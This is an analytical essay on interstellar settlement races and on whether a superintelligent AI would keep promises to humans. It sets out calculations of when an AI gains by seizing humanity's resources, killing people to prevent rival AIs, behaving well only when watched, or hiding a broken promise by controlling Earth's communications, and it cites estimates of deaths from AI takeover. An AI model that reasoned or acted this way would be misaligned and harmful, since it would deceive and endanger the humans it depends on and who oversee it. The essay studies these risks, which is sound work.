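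They could try to catch settlers who have stopped at a star to rebuild. But the frontier in Hanson's model already advances as fast as any lineage can without dying out, so pursuers who face the same dangers and make the same stops can't catch up. Long-range weapons become less useful with distance, because a target can dodge by moving unpredictably. Hanson concludes that "central threats and rewards" can no longer coordinate behaviour at the frontier once enough settlers with varied aims are moving away fast enough. A government could still send orders by radio. If the frontier were 1,000 light years away and moving at 0.34 of light speed, an order would reach it in about 1,500 years, but someone there would have to be willing to enforce it.

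Hanson does not say how long the window stays open. It might be only a few decades if the economy doubled every year.

A government also has to notice the launch, and this gets harder as the economy grows. Accelerating one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probes to 80% of light speed takes about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, or eight years of the world's present electricity use. Nobody could hide that today. An economy that used all the Sun's output would use that much energy in about two millionths of a second. Their 5-kilogram antimatter probe would need only nine days of today's electricity use, plus the energy needed to make the antimatter.

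Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, consider how such a chase might shape society. They assume that future people can expand their manufacturing to make full use of any new resources, and can copy natural processes, including some mental ones. Escape and expansion would then be fairly easy for any spacefaring group of reasonable size. A group that wants to avoid control can flee at a large fraction of light speed, or expand in every direction and claim as much as possible. The authorities can also expand first, so fugitives have nowhere to go.

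Enforcing an agreement could therefore start the race it was meant to prevent. A government that fears someone will escape enforcement has a reason to launch early, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is enforcing the agreement or claiming territory.

### Conditions that would end the competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi suggests that settlers in space might face similar pressure.

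Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage. Strong coordination among many parties could do the same without a single ruler. A strong defensive advantage could let each group ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

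Someone who puts each of the three factors at 50% should therefore give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance. If two factors stay at 50%, the third must be under 4% to bring this lower bound below 1%. Assadi does not recommend particular figures, and the calculation assumes that humans neither die out nor lose control to AI first.

A world government might have to last a very long time, because even a million years is only a small part of the future. This is a serious problem if settlement takes thousands of generations, but much less of one if a single launch from the solar system decides most claims.

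Assadi gives the fishers of Alanya in Turkey as an example of coordination without a ruler. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered locations. Each licensed fisher drew a location by lot and moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at each. The fishers enforced the scheme themselves, but they could see each other's boats, and settlers can't take turns at stars thousands of light years apart.

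If territory is easier to defend than to capture, settlers can more easily keep what they hold. But that doesn't determine how territory nobody has reached is divided, so it would not prevent the first race to claim it.

### Why willing rivals may fail to agree

Even rational parties can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. Assadi, drawing on theories of war, discusses two reasons. One is that the parties may have different information about their relative strength, and revealing it can weaken them. To prove that its nuclear missiles would survive an attack, a country might have to disclose where they are.

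The other is a commitment problem. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60–40 without fighting. But the first country would then be stronger, and the second can't be sure that the first won't demand more.

Dividing the stars might be easier in this respect, because a completed swarm could launch all its light probes within hours. Two groups that launched together would need to trust each other only until the probes were too far away to overtake. Trust would be harder to maintain during the decades of growth before launch, when either group could break the truce and pull ahead.

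Each side might deposit something valuable that it would lose if it cheated. Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own. Assadi doubts that adversaries could trust such a machine, citing a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament. Contestants had to write inspection software that looked trustworthy to expert readers but accepted fake warheads as real ones. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass.

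Some writers expect AIs to avoid these problems by showing each other their code. Assadi replies that if future AIs resemble today's machine-learning systems, their code may be no more transparent to them than our brains are to us. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

### Bargaining under threat

Dai grants that negotiation might be easy, but objects that the result could favour whoever is more willing to risk destruction. A simple bargaining rule shows why. Let T be the total that A and B can divide if they agree, and let a and b be what each would get if talks failed. If they share the gains from agreement equally, A receives

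(T + a − b)/2.

In Dai's contest, T is 2 galaxies and each player ends up with 0.75 if they race, so an agreement gives each of them one galaxy. Suppose A can credibly threaten a war that would leave each side with 0.2 of a galaxy. B also cares about bystanders, and considers the harm to them as bad as losing another 0.4 of a galaxy. Then a is 0.2 and b is −0.2, so A gets 1.2 galaxies and B gets 0.8. The numbers are only illustrative, but the outcome has the features Dai describes. The players avoid war and waste no resources, but the more altruistic one gets less, and it can't make the same threat unless it is willing to cause the harm.

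Greenblatt's view that a race would burn very little answers part of this objection. If racing left each player with 0.99 of a galaxy, a threat to race would gain almost nothing, though a threat of war would still work. The scorched-earth tactic in *Space races* gives cautious groups a threat of their own, because invading for resources is pointless if their owner can scatter them. B might also doubt A's threat, because A would lose a full galaxy by carrying it out. But B would have to act on that doubt and risk being wrong, and a cautious party is the least likely to take that risk.

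An unfair settlement can still remove the pressure for haste. A group that is sure of 0.8 of a galaxy has no more reason to hurry than one that is sure of 1.2. But if both sides knew beforehand that their shares would depend on their strength at the time of the talks, they would race to become strong first.

### Proposals to divide space in advance

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed a slower path that would leave time for such agreements. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

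According to the LessWrong post *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, the scenario's supplement on space governance warns that people who expect to divide the future by bargaining power will compete for that power during the most dangerous years of AI development. One of its ideas is to hand out claims on space in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. If everyone waited, they would lose very little. A lone expander that delays a thousand years loses about one five-millionth of the galaxies within reach.

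The post's main objection is that letting people sell their claims would turn today's wealth into permanent ownership of galaxies. It compares this to Russia after communism, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It suggests banning sales, or allocating only the first 1,000 light years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to a future competition or civic process.

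At the density *Space races* uses, the first 1,000 light years contain about 17 million stars, or one in 600 trillion of those within reach, so people could correct their early mistakes in nearly all of space. But they would have to stop anyone from leaving early for the unallocated shells, and the competition for each shell could become another wasteful race. One commenter worried that people would win later rounds by cloning themselves, and the post's author suggested counting all the clones as one person.

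A simpler treaty could allow missions beyond the solar system only with broad international consent. Governments might accept this more readily now, while few people have a stake in such missions, than later, when they can see who would win.

Any of these schemes needs enforcement far from home. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from the same supplement, that every probe would carry a superintelligent guard. The guard would keep enough power to overrule the colony, block wasteful racing and stop the colonists from seizing space that belongs to others. It would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of itself. Forethought argues that punishment from another galaxy would come millions of years too late, so enforcement has to be local and prevent violations.

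This could solve Hanson's problem, because the means of enforcement would travel with the settlers. But it would have to be ready before the first probe left, and Forethought accepts that departures might have to wait while people decide on the rules.

The proposal has serious drawbacks, as Forethought acknowledges. A bad set of rules could become permanent. If all the guards were identical, one bug could endanger every colony, but using many designs would raise the chance that at least one was flawed. The guards would also need to watch industry closely. Forethought would probably oppose the proposal if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. The proposal requires perfect reliability because one rogue colony might be able to destroy the universe. A plan that only had to prevent racing could tolerate a few failures, since most stars near a rogue colony would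 already be occupied.

*On Owning Galaxies* doubts that human property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence. If it is right, dividing space among humans is useless unless the AIs have a reason to respect the division.

### Whether rivals would punish a broken promise to humans

A superintelligence might keep an agreement with humans to protect its reputation. Humans may be too weak to punish it for cheating, but its rivals might refuse to deal with it afterwards. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* makes a similar argument about alien civilizations. The argument could apply much sooner to rival AIs in the same solar system.

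Let G be what the AI gains by expropriation, L the value of its agreements with rivals, and q the probability that the breach would cost it those agreements. Reputation is then enough to protect humans when

G ≤ q × L.

In Dai's contest, L is a quarter of a galaxy. If humans hold one solar system in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, G is about 10⁻¹¹ of a galaxy, so any q above 4 × 10⁻¹¹ would deter the AI. If the AI had promised humans a tenth of a galaxy, q would have to be at least 40%. Reputation therefore protects a small human holding much better than it protects a large promised share.

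The size of q depends on what rivals infer from the AI's behavior. Suppose a trustworthy AI never breaks a promise, while an opportunist breaks one whenever it expects to profit. A visible breach then proves that the AI is an opportunist. A kept promise is only weak evidence that it is trustworthy, because an opportunist would usually behave well when watched. If a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is trustworthy, and that a watched opportunist would keep its word 90% of the time, seeing the promise kept raises that chance only to 53%.

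The argument fails if the breach stays secret. An AI that controlled all communication from Earth could describe a seizure as a sale, or blame the loss on an accident. It might not need to break its word at all if humans could sell their claims and it could persuade them to accept a low price.

Distance makes cheating easier to hide. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth agrees to run blissful minds on his computers if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. Earl can't easily tell what Andy's computers are running. If he learns after 2 million years that Andy has cheated, Andy will already have benefited from Earl's cooperation for that long, and the news may take even longer to reach Andy's other partners. A promise to keep humans alive as simulated minds would be just as hard to check.

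Rival AIs may also know that one of them broke a promise to humans and not care. People seldom judge a business partner by how that person treats ants, and powerful AIs might likewise see a broken promise to humans as little evidence about promises between equals. They would also depend less on reputation if they could read each other's code or rely on treaty bots. They could even agree to divide humanity's resources among themselves, and an AI that took part would then be keeping its promise to the others.

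A superintelligence far ahead of everyone else has no rivals to reassure by keeping its promises to humans. Even among equals, this incentive may not last. Once the rivals have agreed on a division and launched probes that nothing can overtake, they may have little left to negotiate. An agreement that ended the race could therefore remove a reason for an AI to keep its promises to humans, unless it expected to meet other civilizations later. Humans would be in a stronger position if the rivals' agreement included a share for them, enforced by the same machines that enforced the rest of the division.

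## When a race would make it pay to seize humanity's resources

If no machine enforces a share for humans, a superintelligence that cares only about its own total will keep its promises to them when the gain from expropriation, G, is no larger than b/ρ, the present value of what it would lose. A race can break this condition by raising G, because a little more wealth today may win territory that a rival would otherwise take. It can also raise the discount rate ρ, which reduces the present value of what the AI gets by cooperating.

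### The gain from a seizure

The following calculation is an illustration. Suppose an AI and the humans around it hold one unit of resources between them, of which humans hold a share s, and the AI's own resources double every D years. If it seizes the humans' share, it has at once what it would otherwise have had after

D × log₂(1/(1 − s)) years.

If resources double every year, taking half of everything saves a year of growth, and taking 1% saves about five days. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and taking a share of that size saves a fiftieth of a second.

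The gain, as a fraction of what the AI would otherwise obtain, is the time saved multiplied by the fraction lost per year of delay. In the table, D is one year, the aliens' frontier would meet the AI's in a billion years, and the local rival holds as much as the AI does before the seizure. The AI and the local rival divide future resources in proportion to what they hold.

| Humans' share of starting resources | Time saved | Gain with no rival | Gain with aliens a billion years off | Gain with an equal local rival |
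|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 seconds | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% | 5 days | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 33% |

The last column comes from comparing the AI's share of the future before and after the seizure, which gives a gain of exactly

s/(2 − s).

The doubling time cancels out because faster growth reduces the time a seizure saves but increases the loss from each day of delay.

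Without a local rival, an AI's gains from seizing humanity's resources are tiny fractions of an enormous total. Even so, a fiftieth of a second is worth about 200 stars to it. An AI that wants only resources and loses nothing by breaking its word would therefore seize even the smallest holding in the table, though it would take very little to stop it.

One thing that might stop it is the cost of the seizure itself. If taking the humans' resources uses up or destroys a fraction c of everything, the AI ends up with 1 − c, whereas it would have had 1 − s by leaving them alone. So it gains only if

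c < s,

whether or not it has rivals. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give an example in which a war between humans and AIs destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40% of the total to each side. An AI in that position should fight only if humans hold more than 60%.

The relevant row of the table depends on when the AI acts. Earth's share of sunlight is the right figure for an AI whose industry already fills the solar system, but a new superintelligence starts on a planet where humans own nearly everything. If humans hold 99%, seizing it saves the AI 6.6 years and nearly doubles what it can expect to gain against an equal local rival. With no rival, the seizure gains it only about one part in a billion.

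The rival can also seize what humans hold. Suppose humans cannot defend their property and the AI expects the rival to take it. The AI's choice is then between having the humans' share and facing a rival that has it, so the gain rises to

s/(1 − s).

For a 1% share, this doubles the gain to about 1%. For a 50% share, the AI ends up with two-thirds of the future if it moves first and one-third if the rival does. For this reason, an AI might break its promise even if it would gladly have left the humans alone had it trusted the rival to do the same.

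A small share can matter much more if the stronger side takes everything, as in the basic version of *Space races*. Suppose two AIs each hold 49.5% of the resources and humans hold the remaining 1%. Whichever AI takes that 1% wins every target, so the humans' property is worth the whole reachable universe to both of them. This holds only when the gap between the AIs is smaller than the humans' share. If one AI held 60% and the other 39%, taking the last 1% wouldn't change which one won.

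An AI that doesn't know its rival's strength has less to gain from seizing resources. Suppose it thinks the ratio of its resources to the rival's could be anything from a half to two, with equal percentage changes equally likely. Seizing 1% then raises its chance of being the stronger from 50% to about 50.7%. Uncertainty therefore reduces the gain to roughly what it is when the two sides divide the future in proportion to their resources.

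### How a race devalues cooperation

A race also reduces the value of keeping a promise. A benefit of b a year is worth about 3b at a discount rate of 35%, which is the annual loss from delay against an equal local rival with yearly doubling. If the only rivals are aliens a billion years off, the same benefit is worth about 670 million b.

If an AI has promised humans a tenth of everything, breaking the promise would increase its own holdings by a ninth, or 11%. At a discount rate of 35%, it should keep its word only if cooperation brings in at least 3.9% of its holdings every year. If its only rivals were distant aliens, cooperation would need to bring in only one part in six billion of its holdings a year.

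These figures assume a constant discount rate, but the pressure from a local rival ends when growth does, after at most about 47 years of yearly doubling. If an AI discounts at 35% for 47 years and then at the rate set by distant aliens, a benefit that continues throughout is worth about 500b. If the race lasts only ten years, the benefit is worth more than 30 million b. A short race, however intense, would therefore do little damage to a promise whose benefits really last hundreds of millions of years.

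If the benefit consists of ordinary resources that the AI could reinvest and double every year, the whole stream is worth only b. But that would be true even without rivals.

Some benefits help to win the race, and these need a different calculation. Suppose that cooperation with humans raises the AI's growth rate by ε a year until the race ends T years from now. Its resources will then be larger by a factor of e^(εT). A seizure today multiplies them by 1/(1 − s). Cooperation leaves the AI with more if

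εT > ln(1/(1 − s)).

Over ten years, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year is worth as much as seizing 1% of the starting resources. To match seizing half, humans would have to add about seven percentage points a year. The timing of human help doesn't matter as long as it has had its effect by the end, because the AI's share depends only on what it holds then. For much the same reason, Hanson's colonists are infinitely patient about investments that keep up with the frontier.

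### Whether humans would have enough to offer

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think ordinary trade could supply such benefits. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their argument starts from a game in which humans and an AI each decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

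A promise of peace would not help, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep making deals until one attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained more from trade than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more rounds, which is right only for a patient AI. At a discount rate of ρ per round, endless trade is worth 3/ρ. For any rate above 0.06%, that is less than the 5,000 an attack is worth, so no number of rounds is enough. With one deal a day, an attack is worth about four and a half years of undiscounted trade. An AI that discounts at 20% a year would keep trading, but one that discounts at 35% would attack,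 because it values all future trade at little more than three years' worth.

Even when peace would leave both sides better off, each may attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would help by giving each side a reason to expect trade.

All of this requires that humans have something to sell. The usual reason to think they would is comparative advantage: even someone who does every job better than a neighbour can gain by leaving some of the work to that neighbour. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers. It could use robots to maintain its servers more efficiently than people can, but controlling the robots would take computing power away from finding primes. If the AI is short of chips, it does better to hire humans, who don't need chips to live.

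The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because humans need energy too. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. This exception is especially worrying if the AI is in a race, because Binder expects electricity generation to grow slowly at first, so energy could be scarce in the early years, when speed matters most. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might remove the shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors.

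In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep a trading partner alive. It implies that two countries gain by trading if both will exist anyway, but not that a worker produces more than others could produce with the same land and food. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but people sent many of them to glue factories.

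A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI alignment through comparative advantage* adds that an AI, unlike a person or a country, has no fixed size, so it can add hardware and do the extra work itself. Growth makes this objection stronger. If an AI can double its resources in a year by reinvesting them, whatever it sets aside to support humans has to return at least 100% a year to be as good an investment. Few human jobs are likely to return that much for long.

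Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not protect humans from an AI that could defeat them while losing almost nothing and had no use for their work. They focus mainly on AIs of roughly human ability, and they think an AI would have to be very powerful before peace stopped being in its interest. Neither they nor Yudkowsky considers how having a rival changes the AI's choice. A rival makes the AI quicker to abandon trade that benefits it slowly, but also raises the value of anything humans could contribute immediately.

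### The cost of sparing humanity

If humans have little to sell, their survival may depend on how much an AI would give up by leaving them alone. Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 from the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth $170 billion. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't give it to a stranger just because he is rich. Likewise, an AI that captures all sunlight except Earth's share has slightly less energy than one that captures all of it, so it needs some reason to spare Earth's share.

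The direct loss is probably larger than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, however. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a gap that follows Earth would be hard to maintain. Solar collectors inside Earth's orbit must circle the Sun faster than Earth does, so different collectors would keep passing through the gap. Each could turn edge-on while it crossed in front of the Sun as seen from Earth. For a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, simple geometry puts about one collector in 75,000 in that position at any time. The swarm would then give up 30,000 times Earth's share of sunlight, because a gap wide enough to show the whole Sun also lets through a lot of light that misses Earth. With yearly doubling, giving up that much energy would delay the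 AI by about ten minutes.

The page also mentions waste heat. A swarm eventually radiates nearly all the energy it absorbs as infrared. If it did so evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now gets in sunlight, on top of the light coming through the gap, and would warm by roughly 50 °C. The AI would therefore have to aim its waste heat away from Earth or build a shade.

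The AI could instead abandon the planet and keep people alive in shelters. The bodies of 8 billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, five millionths of the sunlight Earth receives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would spare even this much energy only if it valued keeping people alive more than anything else it could do with that energy.

Their argument about time is the most relevant to a race. A superintelligence begins on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn the ground into probes. If it holds back, it starts colonizing later and can reach fewer galaxies. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that it could burn the biosphere for a quick boost of energy. He recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, the biosphere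 holds as much energy as the Sun gives off in less than half a millisecond. That is negligible for an AI with a finished swarm, but it would cover more than a century of the world's present electricity use.

Paul Christiano replied to Soares that an AI with no competitors would give up extremely little by sparing humanity. He guessed that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of the loss would come from the delay caused by keeping Earth livable during rapid industrial growth, which he put at closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt's estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* are similar. He puts the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach.

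At Ord's rate of loss, a lone expander that delayed by a month would lose only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of its future. Christiano points out that most human societies would give up more than a trillionth of their wealth for all sorts of purposes, including helping creatures they hardly care about. For all of humanity, a trillionth is about $100 a year. A similarly small amount of concern in an AI might be enough to save us. Soares does not expect an AI to have even that much, because he thinks making it care slightly about humans is almost as hard as making it share our values.

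The LessWrong thread *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* objects that an AI with a slight concern for humans need not spend a slight fraction of its resources on them. By waiting a month, an AI would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars. An AI that values humanity as much as a thousand stars cares about us, but it would not wait a month. One that sets aside a billionth of its resources for humanity could wait five years. A reply accepts that a small preference for preserving Earth might be outweighed by the galaxies at stake. It adds that an AI concerned only with how matter is finally arranged would have no reason to favour the people using some of it now.

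So the two sides agree fairly closely on how much an AI would lose by sparing humanity's resources, but disagree about the AI's values. A local race would make the loss much larger. With yearly doubling and an equal rival, an AI that delayed by a month would lose about 3% of its future, two billion times the fraction a lone expander would lose. Slight concern for humanity would then no longer be enough to keep the AI from seizing those resources.

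Christiano and Greenblatt both make an exception for this case. Christiano thought that if humanity died after AIs took over, the most likely reason would be conflict between powerful AIs, because an AI that moved a couple of days sooner might get a much larger share of the resources. This seems too strong for the growth rates considered so far. Moving two days sooner increases an AI's share by 0.2% if its resources double every year and by about 2% if they double every month. For two days to increase its share by a third, its resources would have to double every two days, or the stronger side would have to take everything.

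Greenblatt's exception covers AIs that cannot coordinate in a massive industrial race, and AIs that are impatient for some other reason. He suggests that a slight concern for humans might fail to protect them if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than a millionth of what it valued. The loss can exceed a millionth even in a very one-sided race. If resources double every year, an AI has to hold 99.998% of them before a month's delay loses it less than that. Between equal rivals, the loss would fall that low only if resources took about 29,000 years to double. Against aliens a billion years away, a month's delay would lose the AI only about one part in eight billion.

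Soares doubts there would be a long struggle over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, human survival would depend almost entirely on that AI's values and very little on the race. If Christiano is right about the rivals, an AI might kill people it would have preferred to spare.

### Removing humans as a threat

An AI may attack humans even if it has no use for their property. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second might be a serious opponent to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to destroy humanity than to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a second one.

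A lone expander has a far stronger motive to stop humans from creating a rival than to take Earth's resources. A new rival of equal strength would take half of everything the expander could otherwise have. A one in 2.5 billion chance that humans would create such a rival therefore reduces its expected resources as much as a year's delay. Limiting humans to very few resources would not make this danger negligible if they can build a superintelligence with a small amount of hardware.

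But the AI could remove this danger without killing anyone. It could confiscate advanced chips and leave people their homes, farms and cities. Christiano expects a moderately advanced AI civilization to need much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. Another commenter under Soares's post suggests assigning several superintelligent guards to each person, which would still take only a trivial share of the AIs' resources. The AI can spare these guards only once it has a large industry, so its reasons for violence are strongest while it is still weak.

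Greenblatt separates deaths caused by the takeover itself from those caused by industrial growth. If misaligned AIs took over, he guesses that growth would kill about 30% of people on average. If growth did not wipe out humanity, he expects the takeover itself to kill around 25%, because killing can make it easier to win or keep power. Overall, he estimates that half of all people would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

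Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks the two kinds of death are harder to separate. He expects humans to fight back rather than wait for industry to make the planet unlivable, so he predicts either relatively few deaths or complete extinction. An AI that set out only to take property might then find itself in a war. In the calculation above, c would include everything destroyed in that war, which might make a seizure that looked profitable unprofitable.

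A rival makes human resistance more important. Two AIs of equal strength could each be reluctant to fight humans because it could fall behind the other, and either might welcome human allies. If one AI attacked people and lost 1% of its resources, it would lose about 0.5% of its future to the other. But each AI might also fear that humans would side with its rival, and attack people first to prevent that.

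### How long the temptation lasts

An AI in a local race gains most by seizing humanity's resources at the beginning. Suppose humans hold as much as the AI at first, their holdings stay constant, and the AI and an equal rival both double their resources every year. If the AI seizes the humans' holdings at the start, its share of the future rises by 33%. Waiting two years cuts the gain to 11%, waiting five years cuts it to 1.5%, and waiting ten years cuts it to 0.05%. After 31 years, the humans' fraction of the total is about as small as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. If doubling took four years, each of these periods would be four times as long.

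The AI is also weakest at the beginning, when a war with humans would set it back most. Seizing human property makes sense only if there is a period when the AI can already take it with little loss and there is still enough of it to be worth taking. A sudden jump in ability would make such a period likely, because the AI could become overwhelmingly strong before it had built much of its own. If its strength came mainly from factories and power plants, it might no longer need human property by the time it could safely take it. But in a contest where the stronger side takes everything, even a very small amount of human property would remain tempting as long as the two AIs were almost exactly equal.

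Humans might prefer to invest in the same industries and grow as fast as the AI. They would be much richer, but their share of resources would not shrink, so the temptation to seize it would last until the rivals had divided the solar system and launched their probes.

A promised share of the stars is another case, because the AI can break that promise after the race. If humanity's share were a tenth of the galaxies, taking it back would add 11% to the AI's holdings, whether or not the AI had ever had a rival. By then it might be patient enough to keep the promise for a very small continuing benefit, but there would have to be some benefit.

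Because of this difference, an AI that needs resources urgently could borrow them from humans instead of seizing them, and repay the loan after the race, when the same resources would be a trivial part of what it owned. It would gain as much speed as by stealing them, without fighting a war. But humans would be giving up their bargaining power when the AI most needed their resources, and they would be repaid only if the AI still had some reason to keep its word after winning.
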